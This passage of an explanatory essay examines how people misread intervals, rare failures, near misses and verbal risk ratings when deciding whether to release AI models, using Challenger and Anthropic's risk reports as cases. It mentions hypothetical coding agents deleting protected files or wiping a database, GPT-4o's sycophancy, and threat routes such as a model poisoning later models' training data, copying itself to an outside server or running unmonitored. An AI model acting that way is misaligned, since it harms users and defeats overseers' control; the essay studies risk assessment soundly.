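The correct price for the boulder is what an extra 7% chance of winning 250 Ice Dollars is worth to a player who cares only about average winnings. Both groups overestimated the boulder's value, but the group that saw confidence intervals overestimated it by much more. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the gap, but the prices still differed, at 72 against 54. The analysis covered 1,743 people and excluded those who did not give 50% as the chance of winning with equal boulders.

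In a second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, participants distributed 100 balls among 20 distances to show where they expected 100 slides to end. People who had seen confidence intervals produced distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, well below the true 15.3, while those who had seen prediction intervals produced about 17.5. Both groups placed the averages roughly correctly, so the main error among people who had seen confidence intervals was to imagine results as more consistent than they were.

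Experts make the same mistake. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw scientific findings with inferential uncertainty only, outcome variability only, or both. Those who saw only inferential uncertainty significantly overestimated treatment effects.

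Leaving individual variation out of a chart can affect how people explain differences between social groups. In *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022), readers agreed more with explanations that blamed the people in a group for its outcomes when the chart showed only averages than when it also showed how much individuals varied. The paper suggests that confidence intervals might have a similar effect to showing only averages because they are so short.

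Suppose evaluation staff score 10,000 sessions from an old agent and 10,000 from a new one on how well the agent stays within the user's instructions. The old agent averages 60 points and the new one 62, give or take 0.2. The new agent is almost certainly better on average. But if single sessions have a standard deviation of 12 points and follow a bell curve, a random session with the new agent scores higher than one with the old agent only about 55% of the time. If a score below 36 means serious damage, the new agent still causes it in about 1.5% of sessions. A decision-maker who takes the narrow interval as a sign of reliable behaviour might drop a safeguard against that damage.

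This finding is one of the easier ones to apply to evaluation staff, because the data scientists in Zhang's experiments probably have the most similar training. But in a pass-or-fail test, each run scores 0 or 1, so readers can't mistake an interval of 4% to 15% for the range of individual results. That confusion is more likely with graded scores, completion times or measures of how much a model helps people. It also does less harm when the decision depends on totals, such as the expected number of failures in a million uses, because the confidence interval is the right one to use for totals.

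### Too little weight on precision

Variance neglect means giving too little weight to how precise or imprecise a result is. To measure it, a researcher needs to know how much a result should have changed someone's mind. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compare people with a Bayesian, someone who combines old beliefs and new evidence by the rules of probability. If both the belief and the result have bell-shaped uncertainty, the Bayesian follows this formula:

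new belief = old belief + k × (result − old belief)

k = v² / (v² + s²)

Here v is the standard deviation of the old belief and s is the standard error of the new result. The weight k is close to 1 when the result is much more precise than the belief, and close to 0 when it is much less precise.

For example, a decision-maker might expect a failure rate of 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and then see a test result of 10%. If the result comes from 56 runs, its standard error is 4 points and its weight k is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. If it comes from 900 runs, the standard error is 1 point and k is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A reader with variance neglect uses weights that are too similar, such as 0.4 and 0.6.

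| | Bayesian's new belief | New belief with variance neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% failures in 56 runs | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| 10% failures in 900 runs | 8.8% | 7.6% |

If the company's limit is 8%, the large test should stop the release, but this reader would approve it. If the limit is 6%, then after the small test this reader would withhold a model that a Bayesian would release. Variance neglect therefore makes people react too much to weak tests and too little to strong ones, rather than biasing them generally towards caution or risk.

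Vivalt and Coville ran their main experiment at workshops where the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank brought officials together with researchers to plan studies of aid programmes. They report that only 162 of 526 eligible attendees took part, mainly because interviewers could work only during breaks. A table in the paper gives slightly different totals, 180 of 552. People reached by video call or at the banks' headquarters brought the full sample to about 400. Roughly a fifth were policymakers (officials in government agencies), and the rest were researchers or practitioners such as development-bank staff.

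Participants first spread probability over the possible effects of an invented programme on school enrolment. They then saw bar charts of results from two invented studies, with narrow intervals, wide intervals or none, and spread their probability again. The researchers could calculate each person's k from the two answers and compare it with the Bayesian value.

The comparison pointed to variance neglect, but the evidence was noisy. Only 55% of the calculated weights fell between 0 and 1, where they should be. In the analysis limited to participants with weights in that range, they overweighted results with wide intervals relative to results with narrow ones by about 0.12. Two other analyses gave no significant result. A larger comparison group of Mechanical Turk workers showed the bias in all three analyses.

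Participants did take some account of intervals. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would take effect. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to them and 5.7 points more to research. Vivalt and Coville estimate that the reduction would have been 14.5 points if people had read the intervals correctly, but they caution against relying heavily on that figure. The shift towards research is encouraging for release decisions, where the equivalent would be to ask for more tests.

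In the paper's simulation, a typical participant who reads six studies would end up with a 95% range 2.2 percentage points wide, 31% narrower than a Bayesian's 3.2. The simulation models variance neglect by adding a constant to the variance of each new result, and the typical constant was about −1. But subtracting the same amount from every variance makes a reader trust all results too much, without making precise and imprecise results look more alike. In the invented example above, it would raise k from 0.2 to 0.21 for the small test and from 0.8 to 1 for the large one, widening the gap. The 31% is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of insensitivity to intervals.

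Vivalt describes more direct evidence in *Variance neglect*, a blog post about an earlier draft. In one task, people received one interval, such as a 95% interval, and had to work out another, such as the range covering the middle half of the probability. Their answers implied too much uncertainty when the original interval was narrow and too little when it was wide. They seemed to misunderstand what an interval's width meant, which would explain why they gave it too little weight.

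A follow-up experiment with 877 Mechanical Turk workers compared intervals with sample sizes. Participants could offer some of their 100 tokens for the results of a new study, which might help them guess accurately and win a bonus. The study came in seven levels of precision, and the table gives the average offers for the most and least precise versions.

| | Most precise | Least precise |
|---|---|---|
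| What a Bayesian would offer | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Precision shown as a 95% interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Precision shown as a sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

The difference between the two offers more than doubled when participants saw the sample size, but it was still only about a third of the Bayesian's. Participants also offered more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that carried the same information, which suggests they misunderstood at least one of them. About 90% of the online workers failed the screening questions, so these answers come from an unusually attentive minority. Nobody ran this comparison with the policymakers.

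The number of runs can make an AI evaluation look more precise than it is. The hacking test had 500 runs on 50 tasks but was only as informative as 50 independent results. If readers respond more strongly to sample sizes than to intervals, a large number of runs could make them trust such a test too much, so showing the number of tasks would be safer.

The workshop participants probably resemble release decision-makers more than they resemble evaluation staff, since many of them read other people's studies and had to decide what to do with a programme. But they answered questions about invented results, alone and during a break, for a small gift that did not depend on accuracy. A release committee has more time and far more at stake. It also sees many tests at once, so it has more chances to average out an unreliable result but also more results to weigh wrongly.

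### Good news moves people further

The clearest bias in the workshop experiment was a stronger response to good news than to bad. Among the studies shown to each participant, one result was always two percentage points better or worse than the participant's own starting estimate. Even-handed updating would have moved people equally far in either case. Instead, the odds that someone gave the new evidence more weight than their old belief were about twice as high after good news as after bad news. Average k was also 0.17 higher after good news in an analysis that allowed for some error in using the sliders. When Vivalt and Coville kept only people whose k was between 0 and 1, the difference shrank to 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

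Because of this bias, the typical participant responded as if the studies had found an effect 0.23 percentage points larger than they had. Policymakers responded as if it were 0.52 points larger, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

In an invented example, a decision-maker considering a release expects a failure rate of 6% before seeing a test result, which could be either 4% or 8%. Both results would be equally precise, and a Bayesian would give either one a weight of 0.5, moving the estimate to 5% after the good result or 7% after the bad one. Someone who gives good news a weight of 0.6 and bad news a weight of 0.4 would end up at 4.8% or 6.8%. Both estimates are 0.2 points too low, which would matter only if the failure rate were close to the release limit.

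Variance neglect makes this bias worse. Small tests produce more extreme results in both directions, so a reader who doesn't discount them enough and responds more to the favourable ones will become too optimistic as the number of small tests grows. Vivalt and Coville raise the same concern about aid, where small pilot projects often show larger effects than later programmes achieve.

Whether this applies to AI companies depends on what their staff regard as good news. A product team waiting to launch would welcome a low failure rate, much as an official hopes that a programme works. A red-teamer, whose job is to find problems, may be more impressed by a failure. We can't tell from the experiment, because all its participants were judging programmes meant to help people and none had the job of finding fault with them.

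### Do experts do better?

Researchers barely outperformed students in the best-known test of whether people understand confidence intervals. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave 120 researchers and 442 students six false statements about a confidence interval. Both groups accepted about half of the statements on average, and people with more statistical experience did no better.

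Critics replied that the statements were misleading and could be true on another reading. According to *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, the original researchers answered that nothing showed participants had read them that way. The dispute has limited bearing on release decisions, because some of the false readings are subtle, and someone could accept them and still use an interval's width sensibly. Fidler's students made errors that matter more in practice. Of 180 students with some university training, only 16% agreed that intervals get narrower as samples grow, and 73% believed that a 90% interval is wider than a 95% interval from the same data.

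More teaching in a subject doesn't necessarily help either. In *Comparing introductory and beyond-introductory students' reasoning about uncertainty* (2023), physics students predicted what would happen to the spread of measurements if 100 more students did an experiment. About 60% of both introductory and more advanced students correctly answered that it would stay roughly the same. The spread would narrow according to 26% of introductory students and 33% of more advanced students, and the two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable.

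The workshop experiment found no significant differences in either bias among policymakers, practitioners and researchers, or between these groups and the online workers, though it may have been too small to detect modest differences. Detailed knowledge of the programmes didn't reduce the stronger response to good news. One analysis suggested that this knowledge affected variance neglect, but experts also tended to start with firmer beliefs. People with firmer beliefs show little variance neglect on this measure because even a Bayesian who held those beliefs would hardly change them.

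The groups did differ in what they believed beforehand. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville suggest that such differences may come more from the evidence people have already seen than from how they read new results. In a release dispute, an executive and an evaluator could therefore misread a new test result in much the same way and still reach opposite conclusions because they started with different expectations.

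None of these studies tested people who evaluate AI models for a living. These evaluators may have an advantage that the questionnaires don't capture, because they can compare how earlier models behaved after release with the predictions from testing. That feedback could teach them how much to trust a test, but only for failures common enough to show up in use.

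## How do people misread rare failures and past successes?

In most experiments on averages and intervals, people interpret a figure they are given. But many people in an AI company judge a model by using it for weeks. When a failure is rare, people who learn from their own experience can make a different mistake from people who read a stated probability.

### Learning from fifty runs

Suppose a model fails on 1% of runs, and ten testers each try it 50 times. Each tester has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no failures, so roughly six of the ten will see none. About three will see exactly one failure, and one will see two or more. No tester can observe the true rate, because even one failure in 50 is a rate of 2%. The testers' average will be about right, but most of them will have seen a model that appears never to fail. They could correct for this by calculating that 50 clean runs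 rule out only failure rates above about 6%, but few people do that with everyday experience.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested how this affects choices. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices between two options, with real money at stake. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which drew a random outcome from one of the options, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing. The table shows how many chose the gamble in three of the six problems.

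| Choice | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 points for certain, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 points for certain, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |

The 10% chance of losing 32 points most resembles a release decision. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Most students who read the odds avoided the gamble, while most who sampled took it. In general, those who read the odds chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, and those who sampled chose as if it were less likely. The two groups' choice rates differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems.

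The students who sampled usually stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across the two buttons. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students saw that loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

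Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this could explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while the doctor has vaccinated many children and probably never seen one. An executive who reads "1 in 1,000" in a report and an engineer who has watched 200 clean sessions could disagree about an AI model for the same reason.

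### How much of the gap is sampling error?

The students who sampled may have reasoned normally from unrepresentative evidence. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued this in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, after reanalysing the original data. Prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. When Fox and Hadar replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen, most choices fitted the theory, at about the same rate as the choices of students who had read the odds. In a new experiment with 46 students, they also found that people accurately remembered what they had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97 between a student's estimates and the observed frequencies.

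Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and also found that sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. The overall gap was about 10 percentage points by one measure and 13 by another, much smaller than the 36 points in the 2004 experiment. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, put the gap at 18.7 points for choices between a safe and a risky option.

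Some of the gap seems to remain even when people see representative samples. In experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, the gap averaged 14.8 points, though results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues warn that some of these methods changed the task in other ways. For example, requiring people to draw 100 times takes away their choice of when to stop. The review therefore supports Fox and Hadar's view that sampling error is the main cause, but not their claim that it explains almost everything.

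If sampling error were the only cause, a company could correct the error by telling people what their clean runs do and don't rule out. But if experience also reduces the weight people give to a risk, someone who has watched hundreds of clean runs may discount an accurate warning. In a related experiment, people who knew the odds chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 point and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They tended to accept the certain loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. About 77% of people who take that gamble five times lose nothing.

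All these experiments used small sums of money, and their rare outcomes were usually far more common than the failures that worry AI developers. Almost no one would have experienced a 1-in-10,000 failure, so sampling error should be an even bigger problem for such failures.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in harm but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

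Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, participants planned a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. Everyone received the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If release decision-makers react the same way, repeating the correct probability to them may not change their choice.

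People can reasonably become more confident after a near miss, because when the true risk is unknown, each escape from harm is some evidence that the risk is low. But a near miss also shows that something went wrong, and people who count it as a success ignore that evidence.

Suppose two coding agents each complete 200 runs without destroying any important data. The first never touches a protected file. The second deletes protected files in 20 runs, but the files happen to be old copies each time. A test that counts only serious damage gives both agents a perfect score. But if one in ten such deletions would destroy something important, the second agent had only a 12% chance of getting through its 20 deletions without serious damage. Its expected rate of serious damage is about 1% per run (20/200 × 1/10). The first agent's is about 0.05%, assuming a uniform prior for how often it deletes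 protected files.

How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. An evaluation report could describe the second agent's deletions either as "no important data lost" or as "20 files deleted, and only by luck were none of them important".

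Near misses can falsely reassure experts too. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies of flooding and hurricanes in which professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after a near miss. Organisations can still learn from these events. Researchers who studied airlines praised the industry's record of collecting data on near misses, but warned that airlines might be overlooking events they considered harmless, such as false alarms and faulty cockpit displays.

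Past success can encourage people to take risks even when the outcomes are plainly random. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* reports experiments in which people guessed the results of coin tosses and then bet on their next five guesses. In three of these experiments, people whose first guesses were luckier chose riskier bets. An earlier experiment with a cruder measure of risk-taking did not detect the effect.

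### Judging a decision by its outcome

The ratings of the project manager are an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a patient has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and probably add five years to his life, but the operation kills 8% of patients. The physician decides to operate, and the patient either recovers or dies.

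Baron and Hershey told undergraduates everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. The students still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. The students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

Outcome bias makes it hard to learn from release decisions. OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looks worse now than it did beforehand, when testers' unease may have justified only a modest increase in the estimated chance of a flaw. If a launch on equally weak evidence caused no trouble, probably no one would investigate it, and the people who approved it might gain a reputation for good judgement. If each such launch has a 5% chance of ending badly, someone who approves ten has about a 60% chance of seeing none end badly.

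Outcomes are still informative, particularly over many decisions. If a company estimates a 1% chance of a serious problem for each of 100 releases, and 12 have one, its estimates are almost certainly too low. People are biased when they draw a strong conclusion from one outcome even though the original evidence is available.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The rings seal poorly in the cold, and it was about 31°F (−1°C) at launch. Several earlier flights had returned safely with damaged O-rings, so NASA had a series of near misses to learn from.

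On the evening before the Challenger launch, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about the cold forecast. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) describes how participants considered the seven flights with damaged O-rings but left out the flights without damage. The joint temperatures on the seven flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The University of Waterloo uses an excerpt from the paper to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

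| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 |

All four cold launches had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warm ones. This pattern is hard to see from the damaged flights alone, because four were cold and three were warm. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35/8,855, or about 0.4%.

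Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a statistical model to the data from all 23 flights. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. The 13% is quite uncertain because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, which was at 53°F. The researchers also knew from the accident which variable to examine.

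Even with a 13% risk, Challenger's launch would probably have succeeded. It would have been the 25th safe shuttle flight in a row, and outcome bias would have led people to judge the managers who approved it favourably. The 24 earlier successes ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while some working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA had also resisted formal risk estimates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

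The managers in the teleconference knew about the earlier damage and the engineers' concern. Thiokol at first recommended against launching below 53°F. After NASA officials challenged its evidence, Thiokol's managers met privately and reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The commission found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation.

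Later writers have disputed the claim that one better chart would have prevented the accident. The charts that Thiokol sent to NASA that night did not plot damage against temperature for either set of flights. The engineers relied mainly on laboratory tests of cold rubber and on the coldest flight, in which hot gas had passed a seal and left soot. NASA could reply that gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) defends the engineers against the charge that they simply presented their data badly. Roger Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch.

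The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a broader explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers and managers had examined O-ring damage after earlier flights, judged it acceptable and kept flying, until damage that had once alarmed them seemed normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance" and argues that managers did not knowingly break the rules to keep to the schedule. A similar drift could occur at an AI company that compares each model only with the previous one. A chart of all the flights would have helped, but it would not by itself have changed what NASA had come to accept.

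### One vivid failure

People can also give a single failure too much weight. Suppose one coding agent wipes a customer database once in 10,000 independent runs, and another has no failures in 500. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.05% for the first agent and 0.6% for the second. The first has the stronger record, but a committee that has just read the transcript of the deletion might withhold the first agent and approve the second.

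Laboratory evidence for this error is mixed. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* describes an experiment in which people learned from experience and gave rare outcomes too little weight. They gave these outcomes somewhat more weight when they were also extreme, but still too little, because rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremeness.

People who read about a failure may be more likely to overreact to it than those who run the tests. According to *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, people give rare outcomes more weight when someone explicitly presents those outcomes to them. A committee's papers present a rare failure in this way when they include a transcript of it. However, the experiments behind this finding used simple choices and judgements, so they can't show how strongly a committee would react to a detailed account of a real failure.

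A strong reaction to one failure is sometimes right. The transcript may show that the damage is worse than the committee had assumed, which lowers the failure rate it should accept. The prompt may also cause the failure nearly every time, in which case an attacker could reuse it. Staff can check by rerunning the prompt. If the failure does not recur in 1,000 attempts, it was probably a rare accident.

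### Pressure to launch

Pressure to launch could make people read results favourably without anyone falsifying them, for example by checking bad results more thoroughly than good ones. Suppose a safety test passes 20% of unsafe models. If staff accept every pass but repeat the test after a failure and use the second result, unsafe models will pass 36% of the time (20% plus a fifth of the remaining 80%), assuming the two results are independent. Each repeat may seem reasonable, as did Anthropic's follow-up with the five people who gave worrying answers about Opus 4.6.

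Pressure can also shift the burden of proof. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, told the Challenger commission that the company normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but this time had found itself trying to prove that they would not work. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at NASA's urging and to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan puts less weight on deliberate concessions and more on a schedule that had shaped everyday judgements for years. Pressure plays a role in both accounts, but we can't tell from one case how much difference it made.

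The closest measurements come from a study of NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's importance. Other differences between missions could explain this pattern, but in follow-up laboratory experiments both factors also helped people tell near misses from successes. The study measured emphasis on safety, which is related to launch pressure but not the same. Development officials' stronger response to good news is also relevant, although they faced no deadline.

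Evidence about pressure at AI companies comes mainly from what staff tell reporters. In November 2026, Axios published an account based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees questioned whether the companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety. Some believed the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

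OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. IBTimes UK notes that the Axios report did not name the employees who feared for safety or include a response from executives to that particular allegation.

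These employees may know things that outsiders don't, and given the number of sources, the concern is unlikely to be confined to one or two people. But worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the report can't establish how common the fear is. It also describes what employees fear executives will do, but doesn't identify a test result that someone read too favourably because of a deadline. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier shows that a planned launch date does not always determine whether a model is released.

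## What is lost when a spread is summed up in a word or a single number?

A decision-maker facing a launch date may read little more than the overall rating in a long risk report. In its 186-page August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rates the risk of models acting harmfully on their own as "low". Earlier in the year, it had rated that risk "very low".

### From "very low" to "low"

The wording comes from an October 2025 practice report, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR explained the phrase in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by quoting Anthropic's statement that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. A reader can't tell from either phrase whether the chance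 is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk higher for Claude Mythos Preview, although the company called it the best-aligned model it had made so far. The rating rose because the model was much more capable and worked with less supervision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for its August rating. A passage that Mowshowitz discusses adds that Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

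| Report | Main models | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | No sign of dangerous goals, limited ability to hide them, monitoring |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Greater capability and more independent use |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" | Recent incidents and greater uncertainty |

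None of these reports appears to attach a probability to its rating. The April report contains a number, but it describes the size of the harm. Anthropic's example of a "very large increase" in danger is a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as from 2% to 3%. The report describes only in words how likely a model is to cause such a rise. Anthropic says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy itself requires an overall assessment without setting a numerical scale.

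The ratings are also hard to compare because they don't all describe the same thing. The February rating concerned "catastrophic" outcomes and the April one "significantly harmful" outcomes. In February, Anthropic considered eight routes to harm, two of which involved other AI developers and governments. In April it considered six, because Mythos Preview was not on general release. The August report covered eight again.

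Below the overall rating, Anthropic grades each reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong. Several of these grades fell between February and April.

| Route to harm | Reason for reassurance | February | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data of later models | The model seems to lack the inclination | Strong | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Checks on the data | Moderate | Weak |
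| Copying itself to an outside server | Monitoring of internal use | Moderate | Weak |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | The model seems to lack the inclination | Moderate | Weak |

Other grades stayed the same, and Anthropic may have judged more strictly in April. Still, someone who read only "very low" both times would have missed these changes. The words "but higher than for previous models" helped, but the reader can't tell from them whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

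In August, Anthropic broke misalignment risk into parts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains that each part is the chance that a kind of misalignment occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, the post lists the chance as high and the other two terms as low.

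Words like "high" and "low" can't be multiplied. Suppose "high" means 90% and harm is measured on a scale where 1 is a catastrophe. If both "low" ratings mean 10%, the product is 0.9%. If both mean 1%, it is 0.009%. Two readers could accept every step of the argument and still differ by a factor of 100 on the result, though splitting the risk into steps does help them see which one they doubt.

A verbal rating can also be wrong because the facts behind it were wrong, and defining "low" on a scale doesn't protect readers from that. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August document disclosed an eleven-month gap in the bioweapon filters and downgraded a safety verdict from February.

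### How people read words for probability

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described how a phrase can hide disagreement about the odds. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a senior State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the people who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

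Richards Heuer, another CIA veteran, describes a more systematic test in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Twenty-three NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports read sentences that were identical except for the phrase expressing probability, and gave the percentage they thought each phrase meant. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases.

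Context makes this worse. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found in 1986 that people attach a higher number to the same expression when it describes a more common event. A reader who thinks AI catastrophes are fairly likely in general may therefore take "low" to mean a higher probability than a reader who thinks they are far-fetched, and neither will notice that they read the word differently.

One remedy is to publish a definition of each word, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. It uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave just over 200 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers were too close to 50%, even from people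 who could consult the definitions, and they varied with people's views on climate change.

Putting the numerical range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought the answers closer to the official meaning. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pull towards 50% and the same partial improvement when numbers accompanied the words.

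These readers were mostly members of the public reading single sentences, whereas a release committee can ask the staff what they meant. Kent's colleagues could have asked too, but didn't because each of them thought the meaning was obvious. If the IPCC result carries over, people who read "very low" will imagine a larger risk than the staff intended, which is at least an error on the cautious side. But the IPCC's scale would not suit AI releases, because a 9% chance of catastrophe counts as "very unlikely" on it, and hardly anyone would accept that risk for a product release. A scale for rare catastrophes needs to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

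### The case for words

Kent called the colleagues who resisted his numerical scale "poets". They thought that giving a number implied more knowledge than anyone had, and they had a point. Nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI model, so there is no observed frequency from which to calculate the probability of one. If Anthropic put that probability at 0.3%, newspapers would repeat the figure without its assumptions. Staff might defend it in the next report because they had published it, and a committee might treat a change from 0.3% to 0.2% as progress when only the estimators' mood had changed.

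Giving a range partly addresses this objection. "Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500" doesn't imply precision, and it is still far more informative than "very low". If the staff can't rule out a chance as high as 1 in 20, the decision-maker should know that too.

There is also evidence that numerical judgements contain information that is lost when they are put into words. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed more than 800,000 forecasts of world events. When they rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had used one of a few standard phrases, the forecasts became less accurate, especially those of the most skilled forecasters.

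That result comes from questions settled within months, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. It supports using numbers for questions such as how often a model will delete protected files after release. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the difference between 0.2% and 0.3% may well be meaningless, but the difference between 0.2% and 20% still matters. The objection to false precision is a good reason to use few digits and wide ranges, but not to leave numbers out.

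### Was bin Laden in the compound?

In spring 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send American forces into a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Analysts thought Osama bin Laden might be living there, but months of surveillance had produced no clear picture of him. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) examines how officials discussed the odds that he was there.

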